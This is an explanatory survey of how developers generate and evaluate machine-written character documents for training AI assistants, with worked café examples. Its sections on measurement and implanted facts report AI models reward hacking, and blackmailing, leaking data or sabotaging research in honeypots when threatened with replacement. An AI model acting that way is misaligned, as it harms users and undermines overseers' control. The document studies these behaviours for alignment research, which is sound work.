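# Design choices in synthetic character documents for language model training

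## What synthetic character documents are and how their effect is measured

A character document is a machine-written news article, forum thread, essay, short story or other ordinary text that describes or shows an AI assistant's values and conduct. A developer has a language model write thousands or even millions of these texts, then trains a model on them in the hope that the finished assistant will behave as they describe. The content usually derives from a constitution, which is the developer's written statement of how the assistant should behave and why. Some developers call it a model spec. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used such documents, alongside other methods, for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

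If a developer wants its assistant to tell users unwelcome truths instead of flattering them, it would usually train the model on chat demonstrations, which are example conversations for the model to imitate. In one, a user might paste in the business plan for a café and ask whether it is ready for the bank, and the assistant would answer that the projected takings do not cover the rent. A character document for the same value might be a magazine column about small businesses. The columnist mentions a baker who showed her plan to the assistant and got a plain answer about the rent, then explains that the developer wants the assistant to care more about the baker's savings than her mood.

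Training on either text lowers the same quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and xₜ for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next in the text. The sum normally runs over the whole text of a document, but for a chat demonstration developers usually count only the tokens of the assistant's reply. Training on the demonstration therefore directly makes a frank reply more probable. Training on the column makes a sentence about a frank reply more probable, in somebody else's voice, and whether that makes the assistant any franker has to be tested.

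Some training texts are borderline cases of the definition. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) insert short first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into otherwise unchanged web documents. In these reflections, the future assistant comments on what it has just read. *Open Character Training* (2025) has the model write long encyclopedia-style biographies of itself and hold conversations with itself, and uses the results for fine-tuning.

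### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue any document but has no settled role as an assistant. Midtraining continues the next-token training on selected text. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 billion tokens for pretraining and then 50 billion for midtraining, which resets the learning rate, lengthens the passages the model can handle and adds better data.

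Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations from an outside source. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million such conversations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on text it generates itself. It writes replies or carries out tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

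Researchers use "midtraining" to mean either the last part of pretraining or a separate stage after it. Minder and colleagues mean the cooldown at the end of a pretraining run. Tice and colleagues mean the final tenth of base-model training, and their synthetic documents make up about 1% of it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, mean a separate stage in which they train a pretrained model on documents about its spec before any alignment fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, define the term in much the same way.

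The second usage overlaps almost entirely with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the next-token training of an existing model on machine-written documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes its procedure as midtraining and also as "mechanically equivalent" to SDF. A claim about midtraining may therefore refer to half a billion synthetic tokens within a training stream a hundred times larger, or to 41 million tokens in a short, separate stage, and results from one may not apply to the other.

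### From implanted facts to values

The method grew out of work on false facts. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (April 2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents from an imaginary world in which, for example, bakers set the oven to 450 degrees Fahrenheit and use frozen butter. They had safety applications in mind, such as overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects or misinforming an untrustworthy model about how closely its developer watches it. The training implanted all but the most implausible claims in every model they tried. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern with harder tests in *Believe It or Not*, where plausible falsehoods withstood challenges but claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were brittle.

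Wang and colleagues adapted their method of generating documents from earlier projects, including the "auditing game" of Marks and colleagues (2025), which was about detecting hidden objectives in language models. Kutasov and colleagues draw another lesson from that game, which is that once documents have given a model a detailed picture of a character, fine-tuning on some of the character's traits can bring out the rest.

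Synthetic documents can also make claims about the model itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of fictional documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set said that Claude often does this, and the other said that it never does. A Haiku base model reward-hacked in 4.1% of test responses before this training, in 7.2% after training on the "often" documents and in 2.9% after training on the "never" documents. The shifts are small and the researchers call the work preliminary, but the rate moved in the direction each set described, even though neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

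In 2026 several groups began using synthetic documents to teach models whole characters. Tice and colleagues added stories and reports of well-behaved AIs to pretraining, Li and colleagues wrote documents about model specs, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote them about Claude's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) adapted the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. A description of an honest assistant has an advantage over a false law of gravity because it contradicts little that the model has firmly learned, though it does conflict with decades of fiction about treacherous machines.

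### Two proposed reasons

One explanation is that documents supply knowledge about the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues argue that a base model has acquired nearly all its information from documents and is used to absorbing facts in that form, whereas it mainly learns from chat data how to use what it knows. A model trained on chats in which the assistant recites new facts about its values could even learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about them. To test this, they rewrote each set of documents as chats, putting a suitable question before the same information, and trained separate models on the two versions. The document-trained models recalled facts better and fabricated less, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions.

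Such knowledge could affect conduct because demonstrations are consistent with more than one explanation. A thousand chats in which the assistant finds fault with business plans could come from an assistant that cares about the user's interests or from one that is merely severe. A model that has already read why the developer wants frankness has reason to infer the first. In a toy version of this situation, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that attributed the same cheese preferences to different values, a liking for affordable goods in one case and for American culture in the other. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences, and each extended them to new subjects in line with its own documents.

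The other explanation is that the documents change what the model expects of AIs in general, rather than teaching it facts about a particular assistant. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour a base model draws from when a prompt casts it in a given role. If most AIs in the training text lie and seize power, a model playing an AI will be more inclined to do so. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4 fell back on these expectations in an unfamiliar and dramatic situation. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about admirable AIs, and misbehaviour fell even though none of the stories were aimed at the test scenarios.

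Minder and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of personas. They define a persona as the set of traits, values and style that stays constant across one speaker's text. Inferring a speaker's persona makes their next words easier to predict, so a model that reads enough text should learn to simulate many personas. Post-training then attaches the assistant role to a persona the model can already simulate, a step they call persona binding. On this view, character documents work by adding a good candidate for that role. This is still a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, although they designed their experiments around it.

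The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different choices of corpus. If the text works by giving the model knowledge, it should name the assistant and describe it accurately. If it works by shaping the model's expectations, a short story about a decent robot may be just as effective. Anthropic uses both kinds of text, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why training on documents teaches the model the constitution better than training on chats does.

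### Four kinds of measurement

Recall tests are the most direct. The experimenter asks what the constitution contains, or what the assistant does in some type of case, and compares the answer with the source. Google DeepMind's version is deliberately abstract. The model has to list, for example, five important principles for how language models should deal with people, and a second model scores each item from 0 to 2 by how closely it matches a trait in the developer's list. In the café example, the model would only need to include "tell people when their work has problems" among its answers.

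Open-ended questions ask for the model's own view, such as whether it is ever right to praise a bad plan to spare someone's feelings. Another model usually grades the reply. Kutasov and colleagues got different results when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model may have learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

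In a honeypot evaluation, the model gets an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Li and colleagues used a scenario in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, research sabotage and framing a person for a crime. The score is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves. A honeypot for frankness might put the assistant in charge of the café's accounts, let it find out that the owner will switch to a competing product if the next forecast disappoints, and allow it to edit the forecast.

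Multiple-choice dilemmas present a situation and a few possible actions. They suit small models and base models, which cannot reliably hold a conversation, because the experimenter can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such questions with two actions each, where the bad action is the tempting one, and averaged the results over eight prompt formats that varied the wording and the order of the answers. They generated their training documents from the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions and held out the other 1,503 as a check. Minder and colleagues used a four-option test of their constitution, as well as dilemmas that their training never targeted.

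A good score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. In the Google DeepMind team's work, recall improved first, and early midtrained models could name the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Baines and colleagues trained models on a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews. Two of the models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often, but when assigning crews, one mostly followed it and the other mostly chose the cheapest crew. Earlier work on false facts found a similar discrepancy. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve physics problems, but picked out the true law when Wang and colleagues showed it both descriptions and asked which was right. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM*, which replicates part of that work, concludes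 that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the choice of metric is the core problem.

Kutasov and colleagues found that, across their experimental models, scores on factual recall correlated highly with scores on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. They interpret this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But the models used to compare open-ended and blackmail scores had trained on different numbers of document tokens, so a larger corpus may have raised both scores without one causing the other. They also report that RL improved recall but did not change open-ended scores.

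Training can improve a model's honeypot scores without improving its behavior elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that resembled their honeypots, it misbehaved less in the honeypots but not on a separate automated audit. A low rate of misbehavior in honeypots is therefore most informative when the training data look nothing like them.

### The main studies

The table shows the setups of the studies whose published designs are the most detailed. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its Claude models, and Google has not published the size of Gemini 3 Flash.

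| Study | Date | Model and size | Synthetic text | Stage of insertion | Variable isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | undated | Internal models from S to XL; a Claude Haiku base model | 92.3M tokens (favourable), 149.9M (unfavourable) | After pretraining, before post-training | Whether documents describe Claude as reward hacking |
| Wang and colleagues | April 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku; also Llama 3.3 70B and others | 40,000 documents | Fine-tuning of an existing model | Plausibility of the fact, model scale, amount of data |
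| Slocum and colleagues | October 2025 | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40,000 documents, plus 40,000 web documents | Fine-tuning of a chat model | Method of implanting the fact; its plausibility |
| Tice and colleagues | February 2026 | 6.9B, trained from scratch | About 5.5B tokens | Pretraining and its final tenth; also the final tenth alone | Presence of good or bad AI behaviour in the text |
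| Li and colleagues | May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B | 41M tokens in the scaling tests | Separate stage before alignment fine-tuning | Content of the spec; amount of later fine-tuning |
| Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or their base models | 14M to about 350M tokens | Separate stage before SFT | Document type, documents against chats, corpus size |
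| Google DeepMind | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Not stated | Separate stage before SFT | Midtraining and SFT, alone and together |
| Minder and colleagues | August 2026 | 1.7B and 3B, trained from scratch | About 2.7B tokens of reflections (3B model) | Throughout pretraining, in the cooldown, or both | Point of insertion |
| Baines and colleagues | 2026 | Mainly Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GLM-4.5-Air 110B | 1M to 1B tokens | Separate stage before instruction tuning | Later fine-tuning data; demonstrations in the documents |

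Baines and colleagues discuss three other studies from 2026: Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI on how far alignment midtraining generalises, Cho and colleagues on midtraining with constitutional documents, and O'Brien and colleagues on which properties carry over from later SFT and RL.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence behind advice on writing character documents varies widely in strength. The best evidence comes from controlled ablations, in which the experimenter changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Minder and colleagues come close to this when they compare a model trained on reflections throughout pretraining with one trained on them only during the cooldown. Both models train on the same tokens and go through identical post-training, so the difference between them is the timing.

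A comparison that changes several things at once gives weaker evidence about the effect of any one of them. Kutasov and colleagues plot misbehaviour against the size of the document corpus, but their smaller corpora were not random subsets of the larger ones and differed slightly in content. They expect the distortion to be negligible, and they may well be right. An experiment meant to change only one thing can also change another unnoticed. Wang and colleagues first reported that having a model critique and rewrite each draft substantially strengthened the implanted belief. In June 2025 they discovered that a bug had withheld the background description from the model writing the first drafts, so the rewriting had partly been repairing faulty documents. With the bug fixed, the benefit of rewriting was modest.

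Another kind of evidence is the practitioner's report, in which people who have built such a corpus describe what seemed to help. The Google DeepMind post is an example. Its midtraining tips are, by its own account, the most significant differences between the datasets that worked and those that did not, and most were not tested with ablations. The same post also describes a cleaner experiment, in which the team removed the chat examples that opened in a particular way and retrained the model. The strength of evidence therefore has to be graded for each finding rather than for the publication as a whole.

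A controlled experiment can still give an imprecise result if it uses few random seeds. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions with one seed because repeated midtraining runs cost too much. Li and colleagues used four seeds for their main comparisons and one for their scaling tests.

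## How a corpus of character documents is generated

If a developer sent a language model the same request a hundred thousand times, such as "a document in which the assistant is frank", the corpus would have little variety because the model would keep using the most probable settings and plots. Most developers therefore divide the work into layers. The model lists broad categories of document and splits each into narrower ones before writing any documents. Kutasov and colleagues call this a fanout structure and explain in an appendix how Anthropic used it to build a training corpus meant to resemble ordinary internet text.

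### Anthropic's layers

The process starts with a preamble, a statement of the corpus's purpose that Anthropic adds to the prompt at every layer. Without it, a model prompted to divide "podcast transcript" into subtypes would have no information about what the podcasts were for. The preamble instructs the model to write documents consistent with a world in which Anthropic has published a constitution governing how all Claude models think and behave. Documents may stray from the subject, as a story about a well-behaved AI does, and some should be neutral about the constitution or even critical of it. Any words attributed to Claude must agree with the constitution, because the trained model might otherwise learn that it misbehaves.

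Claude then lists about a hundred document types, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. A subtype like this determines much of a document's point of view, since it implies a speaker, an audience and an attitude.

At the drafting stage, Claude receives a prompt containing one subtype and the whole constitution. It can write several documents in a single context window (the text a model can consider at once), which lets it avoid repeating its earlier drafts. Ten separate requests might produce nearly the same document ten times. The instructions depend on the genre. A blog post about the constitution may quote it, but a science fiction story should not mention it.

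The drafting prompt leaves Claude to choose which part of the constitution to write about, so nothing at this stage ensures that the corpus covers every clause. For a set of chats in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, Anthropic instead had Claude list relevant principles from the constitution, then several kinds of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each kind.

A new instance of Claude, which has not seen the drafting conversation, reviews each document against the constitution, lists its problems, and either rewrites it or returns it unchanged. It is instructed not to penalise a document for covering only a small part of the constitution, which keeps the columns and podcasts from all becoming summaries of the constitution. Rewriting mainly corrects the content, and it has improved results where researchers have measured its effect. Anthropic then sets the quality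 standard for the corpus by scoring the documents for consistency with the constitution and discarding those that rewriting did not fix.

Anthropic generated the fictional stories for its first experiment more simply, by prompting a base model with a single template. The template contained the constitution, followed by a statement that Claude had studied it and written a story of a certain length about superintelligent AI, and ended with the story's title. The base model then continued the text by writing the story.

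### From a clause to a column

Suppose a constitution contains this clause: "The assistant tells people about serious problems in their work, even when they are hoping for praise." The model lists "magazine column" as a document type. It then generates subtypes, including a column for small-business owners by a writer who is tired of motivational advice.

The first draft tells the story of the baker and her café. It says that the assistant tore her plan to pieces and that two in three new cafés close within a year. The reviewing instance objects to both statements. The clause calls for candour but not for harshness, and the constitution cannot support a statistic about cafés. After rewriting, the column includes this passage:

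> A baker in my town spent the winter writing a plan for her own café. The night before she took it to the bank, she showed it to the assistant, hoping for praise, she told me. It told her that her forecast takings would not cover the rent and offered to go through the figures with her. She was cross for an evening, but the company that makes the assistant says it prefers that to her going broke, and I agree.

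The column passes the final scoring and enters the corpus. It shows the behaviour and gives a reason for it without quoting the clause. The baker is unnamed and the town is unidentified, in keeping with Anthropic's restrictions on names, dates and other invented facts.

### Universe contexts and planned examples

Work on false facts has no constitution to start from, so researchers write a universe context instead. Slocum and colleagues define this as a detailed description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences, which can keep the documents in the corpus consistent with each other. If the documents were generated only from the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one might change the length of the Earth's year while another kept it at 365 days.

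Their model then generates document types, specific ideas within each type, and full documents, which it critiques and revises. The main structural difference from Anthropic's pipeline is that the middle step generates ideas instead of subtypes. A subtype, like the French podcast, describes a source that could produce many documents, while an idea describes a single document, such as a trade journal's report that a bakery chain has raised its oven temperatures.

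Some pipelines also divide the universe context into key facts, so that each document has a specific point. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to help describe a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as useful for alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed document types for each key fact, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the documents. The researchers filtered and resampled the document types and ideas to keep them diverse.

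Variety can also come from combining attributes, without nested categories. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the model selects eighteen document types for each fact. The pipeline crosses these with six registers, three lengths and four stances, which range from stating the fact outright to mentioning it in passing. That gives 1,296 combinations, more than enough for the 500 documents the researchers wanted per fact.

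A list of desired traits can serve as a universe context if the developer treats it as a description of an existing assistant. If the list calls for a frank assistant, for example, the documents are written as if the assistant were already frank. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with a "traits document" about Gemini. A short list of traits worked badly because the model applied the traits in situations where they did not fit. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them.

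The team also plans the "what, how and why" of each document before the model writes it. In the café example, the "what" is frankness about flaws, and the "how" is that the assistant brings up the rent before the baker goes to the bank. The "why" covers both the reason for the behaviour and the way the reader learns it. The baker could repeat the assistant's explanation that she still has time to renegotiate the lease, or the columnist could infer the reason. After drafting the document, the model critiques it and ideally rewrites it from scratch. Because the plan gives every document a trait to demonstrate, the developer can control how often each trait appears. The team considers this planning important, though it is one of the tips they did not fully test.

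Baines and colleagues planned their documents even more tightly because they wanted to compare two corpora, one about clerks who follow the fictional shipping charter and one about clerks who maximise profit. They crossed 36 subject domains with 68 document types and assigned each document one component of the relevant rule. A planning model chose the titles, audiences and summaries from a 52-word description of the setting that revealed neither rule. The same writing model then produced two documents from each plan, one for each corpus, so a difference between the trained models is unlikely to come from the choice of subjects.

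### Reflections inserted into existing documents

Minder and colleagues add a short reflection to each of 51.4 million existing web documents, about a tenth of the documents in their pretraining data, rather than writing new ones. They use a classifier to flag harmful documents, then add a random sample of benign ones with the same total number of tokens so that the persona also responds to benign text. The classifier wrongly flags many benign documents, but this does little damage because they receive a reflection too.

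The pipeline inserts a reflection at a random point in each document, because a fixed position could have become a cue. The probability of choosing a point rises steadily over the first fifth of the text, where there is little to comment on, and is uniform after that. The generator, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, receives the constitution, a set of guidelines and only the part of the document before the insertion point. The model in training will also have read only that far, so a reflection that drew on later text would teach it to comment on things it had not seen.

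The generator writes in the first person, a choice the researchers tested separately, and cites relevant articles of the constitution by number. The reflections average 53 tokens and cannot exceed 128. An invented example, for a forum thread where a woman announces that she is about to sign the lease on a café, reads: "Everyone is congratulating her and nobody has asked about the rent. I would ask before she signs, because she will lose her savings if the sums are wrong." The thread then continues as before.

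A special token before the reflection marks the change of speaker. The training loss covers the document and the reflection but not this token. Minder and colleagues also stop the later part of the document from attending to the reflection, and they number the later tokens as if the reflection were not there. The model therefore learns to predict the rest of the document from the same context as in the unaltered version.

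The reflections make up about 0.55% of the training mix. Generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice what it took to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model on the whole mix. The researchers did most of their quality control before the full generation run. Six of them reviewed 83 sample reflections and used the results to calibrate a judge model, which they then used to help choose the generator and improve its prompt.

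With this method the variety comes from the web, so nobody has to invent thousands of subtypes. But because each reflection responds to an existing page, few will cover a clause about something web pages rarely mention, such as how the assistant should behave when its developer wants to retrain it. With a layered pipeline, the developer can generate as many situations where such a clause applies as they want.

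### How the numbers multiply

The size of a layered corpus is a product:

tokens = types × subtypes per type × documents per subtype × tokens per document

A corpus with 100 types, 30 subtypes of each, 10 documents per subtype and 1,000 tokens per document would contain 30 million tokens. These numbers are illustrative, although the resulting 3,000 subtypes fit Anthropic's "several thousand". Anthropic's full mixture, which combined several kinds of document and some stories, came to over 300 million tokens. If documents stay the same length, a tenfold increase requires more subtypes, more documents per subtype, or both.

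| Illustrative plan | Types | Subtypes per type | Documents per subtype | Tokens per document | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 million |
| More branches | 100 | 300 | 10 | 1,000 | 300 million |
| More documents per branch | 100 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 million |
| Some of each | 100 | 60 | 50 | 1,000 | 300 million |

Adding branches would require 300 distinct kinds of magazine column, and the model may run out of real differences long before it reaches 300. Adding documents to each branch would mean a hundred columns by the same weary business writer. These would fill 100,000 tokens, so the developer would probably split them across several context windows. The model would then no longer have all its earlier drafts in context. Experiments on diversity and volume offer evidence about which option improves the trained model more.

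Baines and colleagues took the second route. Their grid of domains and document types has 2,448 cells, and each pass produces two plans per cell. Twelve passes produced a charter corpus of 47.5 million tokens, in documents of about 1,000 tokens each. For their largest corpus, they kept the same grid and ran 36 more passes, which brought the total to 250 million tokens and about 74 documents per cell. Each pass used new titles and summaries, and a check of sixteen passes found no near-duplicates.

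Filtering reduces the yield. In their first twelve passes, 80.6% of the documents survived the judge and the automatic checks, compared with 76.2% in later passes. At a rate of 80%, the 30 million tokens in the example would shrink to 24 million, and a developer who wanted 30 million after filtering would have to generate 37.5 million.

Most of the cost comes from the documents at the bottom of the tree. With the same illustrative numbers, the developer needs one request for the types, 100 for the subtypes and 3,000 for the drafts, at ten drafts per request. Rewriting and scoring the documents one at a time takes another 60,000. Google DeepMind's team advises developers on a budget to save their most expensive model for critique and rewriting. *Shallow Beliefs* instead used its largest model for the universe context and its smallest for the documents, which came to about 200 million tokens.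 Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 20 million tokens from Claude 3.5 Haiku and would have paid about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At the Haiku rate, 300 million tokens would cost about $1,200, or more if every drafting and rewriting prompt included a long constitution.

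## Genre: articles, essays, stories and dialogues

A document's genre is the kind of writing it imitates, such as a blog post, a research paper, a podcast transcript, an essay or a short story. Its format is how the text is arranged in training, either as one continuous passage or as user and assistant turns. Baines and colleagues use both to define midtraining documents, which imitate pretraining data and contain no user or assistant turns.

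Dialogue can be formatted as running text or as chat data. A podcast transcript in which two hosts argue about the constitution is running text, and so is a magazine column that quotes a baker's conversation with the assistant. The baker's conversation becomes chat data if the developer marks the turns and trains the model to produce the assistant's side.

Some experiments change the genre and hold the format fixed, for example by swapping essays for short stories. Others keep the information but rewrite it as chat. Several change genre and format at once, along with the content and the number of training tokens, so their results are the hardest to interpret.

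### Articles and open-ended discussions

Kutasov and colleagues tried several types of document for teaching Claude its constitution. Some documents described Claude as an AI that acts in accordance with the constitution, and others made the same claim about AIs in general. They also tried documents claiming that an AI that follows the constitution in one respect follows it in others. These were meant to link the virtues, so that evidence of one would suggest the rest. In the café example, such a document might claim that assistants that are frank about business plans also admit their mistakes.

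The best results came from texts that imitated ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and from open-ended discussions of the constitution, like a report a student might write about their country's constitution. The imitations of pretraining data did the most to improve answers to questions about the constitution and to reduce misbehaviour in honeypots.

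Kutasov and colleagues believe that discussion lets a model explore the details of the constitution, whereas other documents present it as a list of prescriptions. A thousand descriptive documents can repeat that the assistant tells people about serious problems in their work. Someone writing an essay on the same clause might ask whether it is still kind to be frank with a baker who has already signed a lease, and would have to work out what the clause implies for her.

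They also credit the variety of formatting in the pretraining-style documents. A developer could write only essays if the benefit comes from discussion, but would lose much of that benefit if the variety of formatting is responsible. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the document types differ in their claims and variety as well as in genre. It is good evidence about which of Anthropic's recipes worked best, but weaker evidence about the effect of genre.

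Documents of any genre also leave more room than chats to develop an idea. An essay can follow one line of thought about a principle for several pages, without user turns interrupting it. Essays can also show the model careful reasoning without training it directly on text that imitates its private scratchpad.

### Stories

In Anthropic's first experiment with fiction, the only extra documents were 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs. One model was trained on these stories and then on generic chats, while the comparison model went through only the chat stage. The model trained on stories misbehaved less, which shows that fiction can help without articles. The experiment cannot show whether stories work better than another genre would, because the comparison model was given no extra documents.

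For a later experiment, Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories with a more specific purpose. These came to about 30 million tokens, or 2,500 per story. A model's knowledge of personas draws heavily on human psychology, they reasoned, so the stories should show a character in good mental health. The AI in them sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and keeps its composure in difficult conversations. The narration also describes what this is like from the inside, through an inner monologue or an account of the character's emotions. An invented passage in this manner, for the clause about frankness, might read:

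> She had sent a photograph of the shop with the new awning. The assistant looked at the rent again and noticed how easy it would be to begin with the awning, which would give them both a pleasant minute. But she was seeing the bank at nine, and she had asked because she wanted to know. The assistant decided to give her the figure first, and to stay for as long as she wanted to be angry about it.

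Kutasov and colleagues wanted stories because they can show the kind of decision-making that should lie behind the assistant's conduct, as well as the conduct itself. A news report could record that the assistant gave the baker the figure, but a narrator can also explain that it considered flattering her, why it did not, and how it planned to handle her anger.

Adding the 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypots by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary hard conversations with users, and none targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. A large mixture of documents with an emphasis on positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories account for only part of that drop. Adding stories also enlarges the corpus, which may explain some of the improvement.

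Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters. They believe the psychological themes are important but concede that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. A direct test would compare two sets of stories with the same plots and lengths, one with the inner monologue and one without.

Another possible factor is how closely the character resembles the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. The assistant adopted the behaviour of the characters it resembled and was less affected by the others. It could also pick up a trait that the stories only implied. After training on stories whose characters showed their feelings through negative body language, it stated a corresponding choice in words, though no character had done so.

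If that holds for larger corpora, stories may not need an AI protagonist. A story about a librarian who patiently answers the public's questions could teach an assistant more than one about a starship's noble computer, because the librarian's work is closer to the assistant's. The researchers suggest that such small experiments could inform larger, more realistic training, but they have not yet shown that the effect carries over.

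### Long stories and short scenarios

Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Their main corpus, which sharply reduced misaligned choices, consists of short documents in which an AI in a high-stakes situation takes the good action, and the text explains why it avoided the bad one. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they replaced this corpus with two kinds of story during midtraining.

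One set of stories includes a virtuous being whose name is a special token, a symbol added to the model's vocabulary. The being behaves according to a list of constitutional principles, and the stories vary in place, period and conflict. The other set adds a good AI to public-domain fiction. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gets a happy and steadfast AI companion. In both sets, the virtuous character is often not the main character.

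| Midtraining corpus | Number of texts | Total tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario documents | Hundreds of thousands | About 500 million | Roughly 700 to 1,500 tokens |
| Stories about the specially named being | 28,872 | 346 million | About 12,000 tokens |
| Classic fiction with a good AI added | 5,219 | 881 million | About 169,000 tokens |

The averages are calculated from the published totals, and the range for the scenario documents depends on which part of the collection is counted. All the models in this comparison trained on web data from which Tice and colleagues had removed most discussion of AI. A model trained without synthetic text chose the misaligned action in 31% of the questions the scenarios came from and 22% of the held-out questions. With the scenario documents in midtraining, the rates were 2.3% and 0.8%. Both sets of stories did far worse than the scenario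 documents, and the researchers describe their story-based training as a negative result.

They did find that when the prompt told the model it was the specially named being, the model trained on that being's stories made fewer misaligned choices than a model trained on unfiltered web data. They take this as some evidence that a developer can build good expectations around a persona other than "an AI assistant". But filtering the web data had already lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the main questions, so doing better than the unfiltered model does not prove that the stories helped.

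Tice and colleagues suspect that the long stories contain too little about the AI. A novel has to describe the river, the weather and the other characters, while a scenario document goes directly to the decision. One of the researchers guesses that the stories about the named being contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how it should behave as scenario documents of the same length. If so, the stories' 346 million tokens would contain as much of this description as about 17 million tokens of scenario documents.

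The scenario documents also had an advantage on the test. The researchers generated them from some of the test questions, and even the held-out questions concern similar dilemmas, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The stories mostly take place in lower-stakes settings. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to generalize from a story about a loyal companion on a raft to a question about how to design its successor. Tice and colleagues say the comparison would be fairer if the stories about the named being were written from the same source as the scenario documents.

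The scenario corpus includes science fiction passages and film plot summaries as well as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters, so fiction as such cannot be the problem. One document is a pitch for a film called "The Watcher Within", about an AI that monitors code in a data centre and has to choose between deception and truth, a choice introduced in the second sentence of the pitch.

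In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the scenario documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. After reasoning training, the three copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues. But on most of the chat tests, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

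OpenAI did not test the long stories, so nobody knows whether they would have done better in conversation. Its result supports the suspicion that the scenario documents did better partly because they resembled the questions. It is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's first story experiment. If training on text about badly behaved AIs can improve a model's scores, perhaps by making alignment a more prominent subject, then a gain over a model that was not trained on the stories is weak evidence that the characters' virtue caused it.

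The studies of fiction made different comparisons, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measured what stories add to a model that lacks them, while Tice and colleagues compared stories with a corpus that closely resembled their test. Anthropic's later stories were also about a fifth as long as those about the named being, and they focused on the AI's thoughts and decisions. Both sets of results are compatible with using fiction to show motives, if the stories are short and much of the text is about the AI's choices.

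### The same information as documents and as chats

Kutasov and colleagues rewrote several sets of their documents as chats. The sets differed in whether they described a trait as something Anthropic wants Claude to have, something Claude tends to have, or a way Claude prefers to act. With light rephrasing, the column about the baker might become a reply to "Do you tell people when their plans have problems?", in which the assistant explains its own frankness and the developer's reasons for it.

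In every set, the documents did better than the chats at recall and at avoiding invented facts, but only slightly better on open-ended questions. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on false facts, where documents taught new information better than chats did.

The smaller gap fits the explanation that models learn facts from documents and learn from chats how to use them. Open-ended questions test behaviour as well as knowledge, and chat training normally helps with behaviour.

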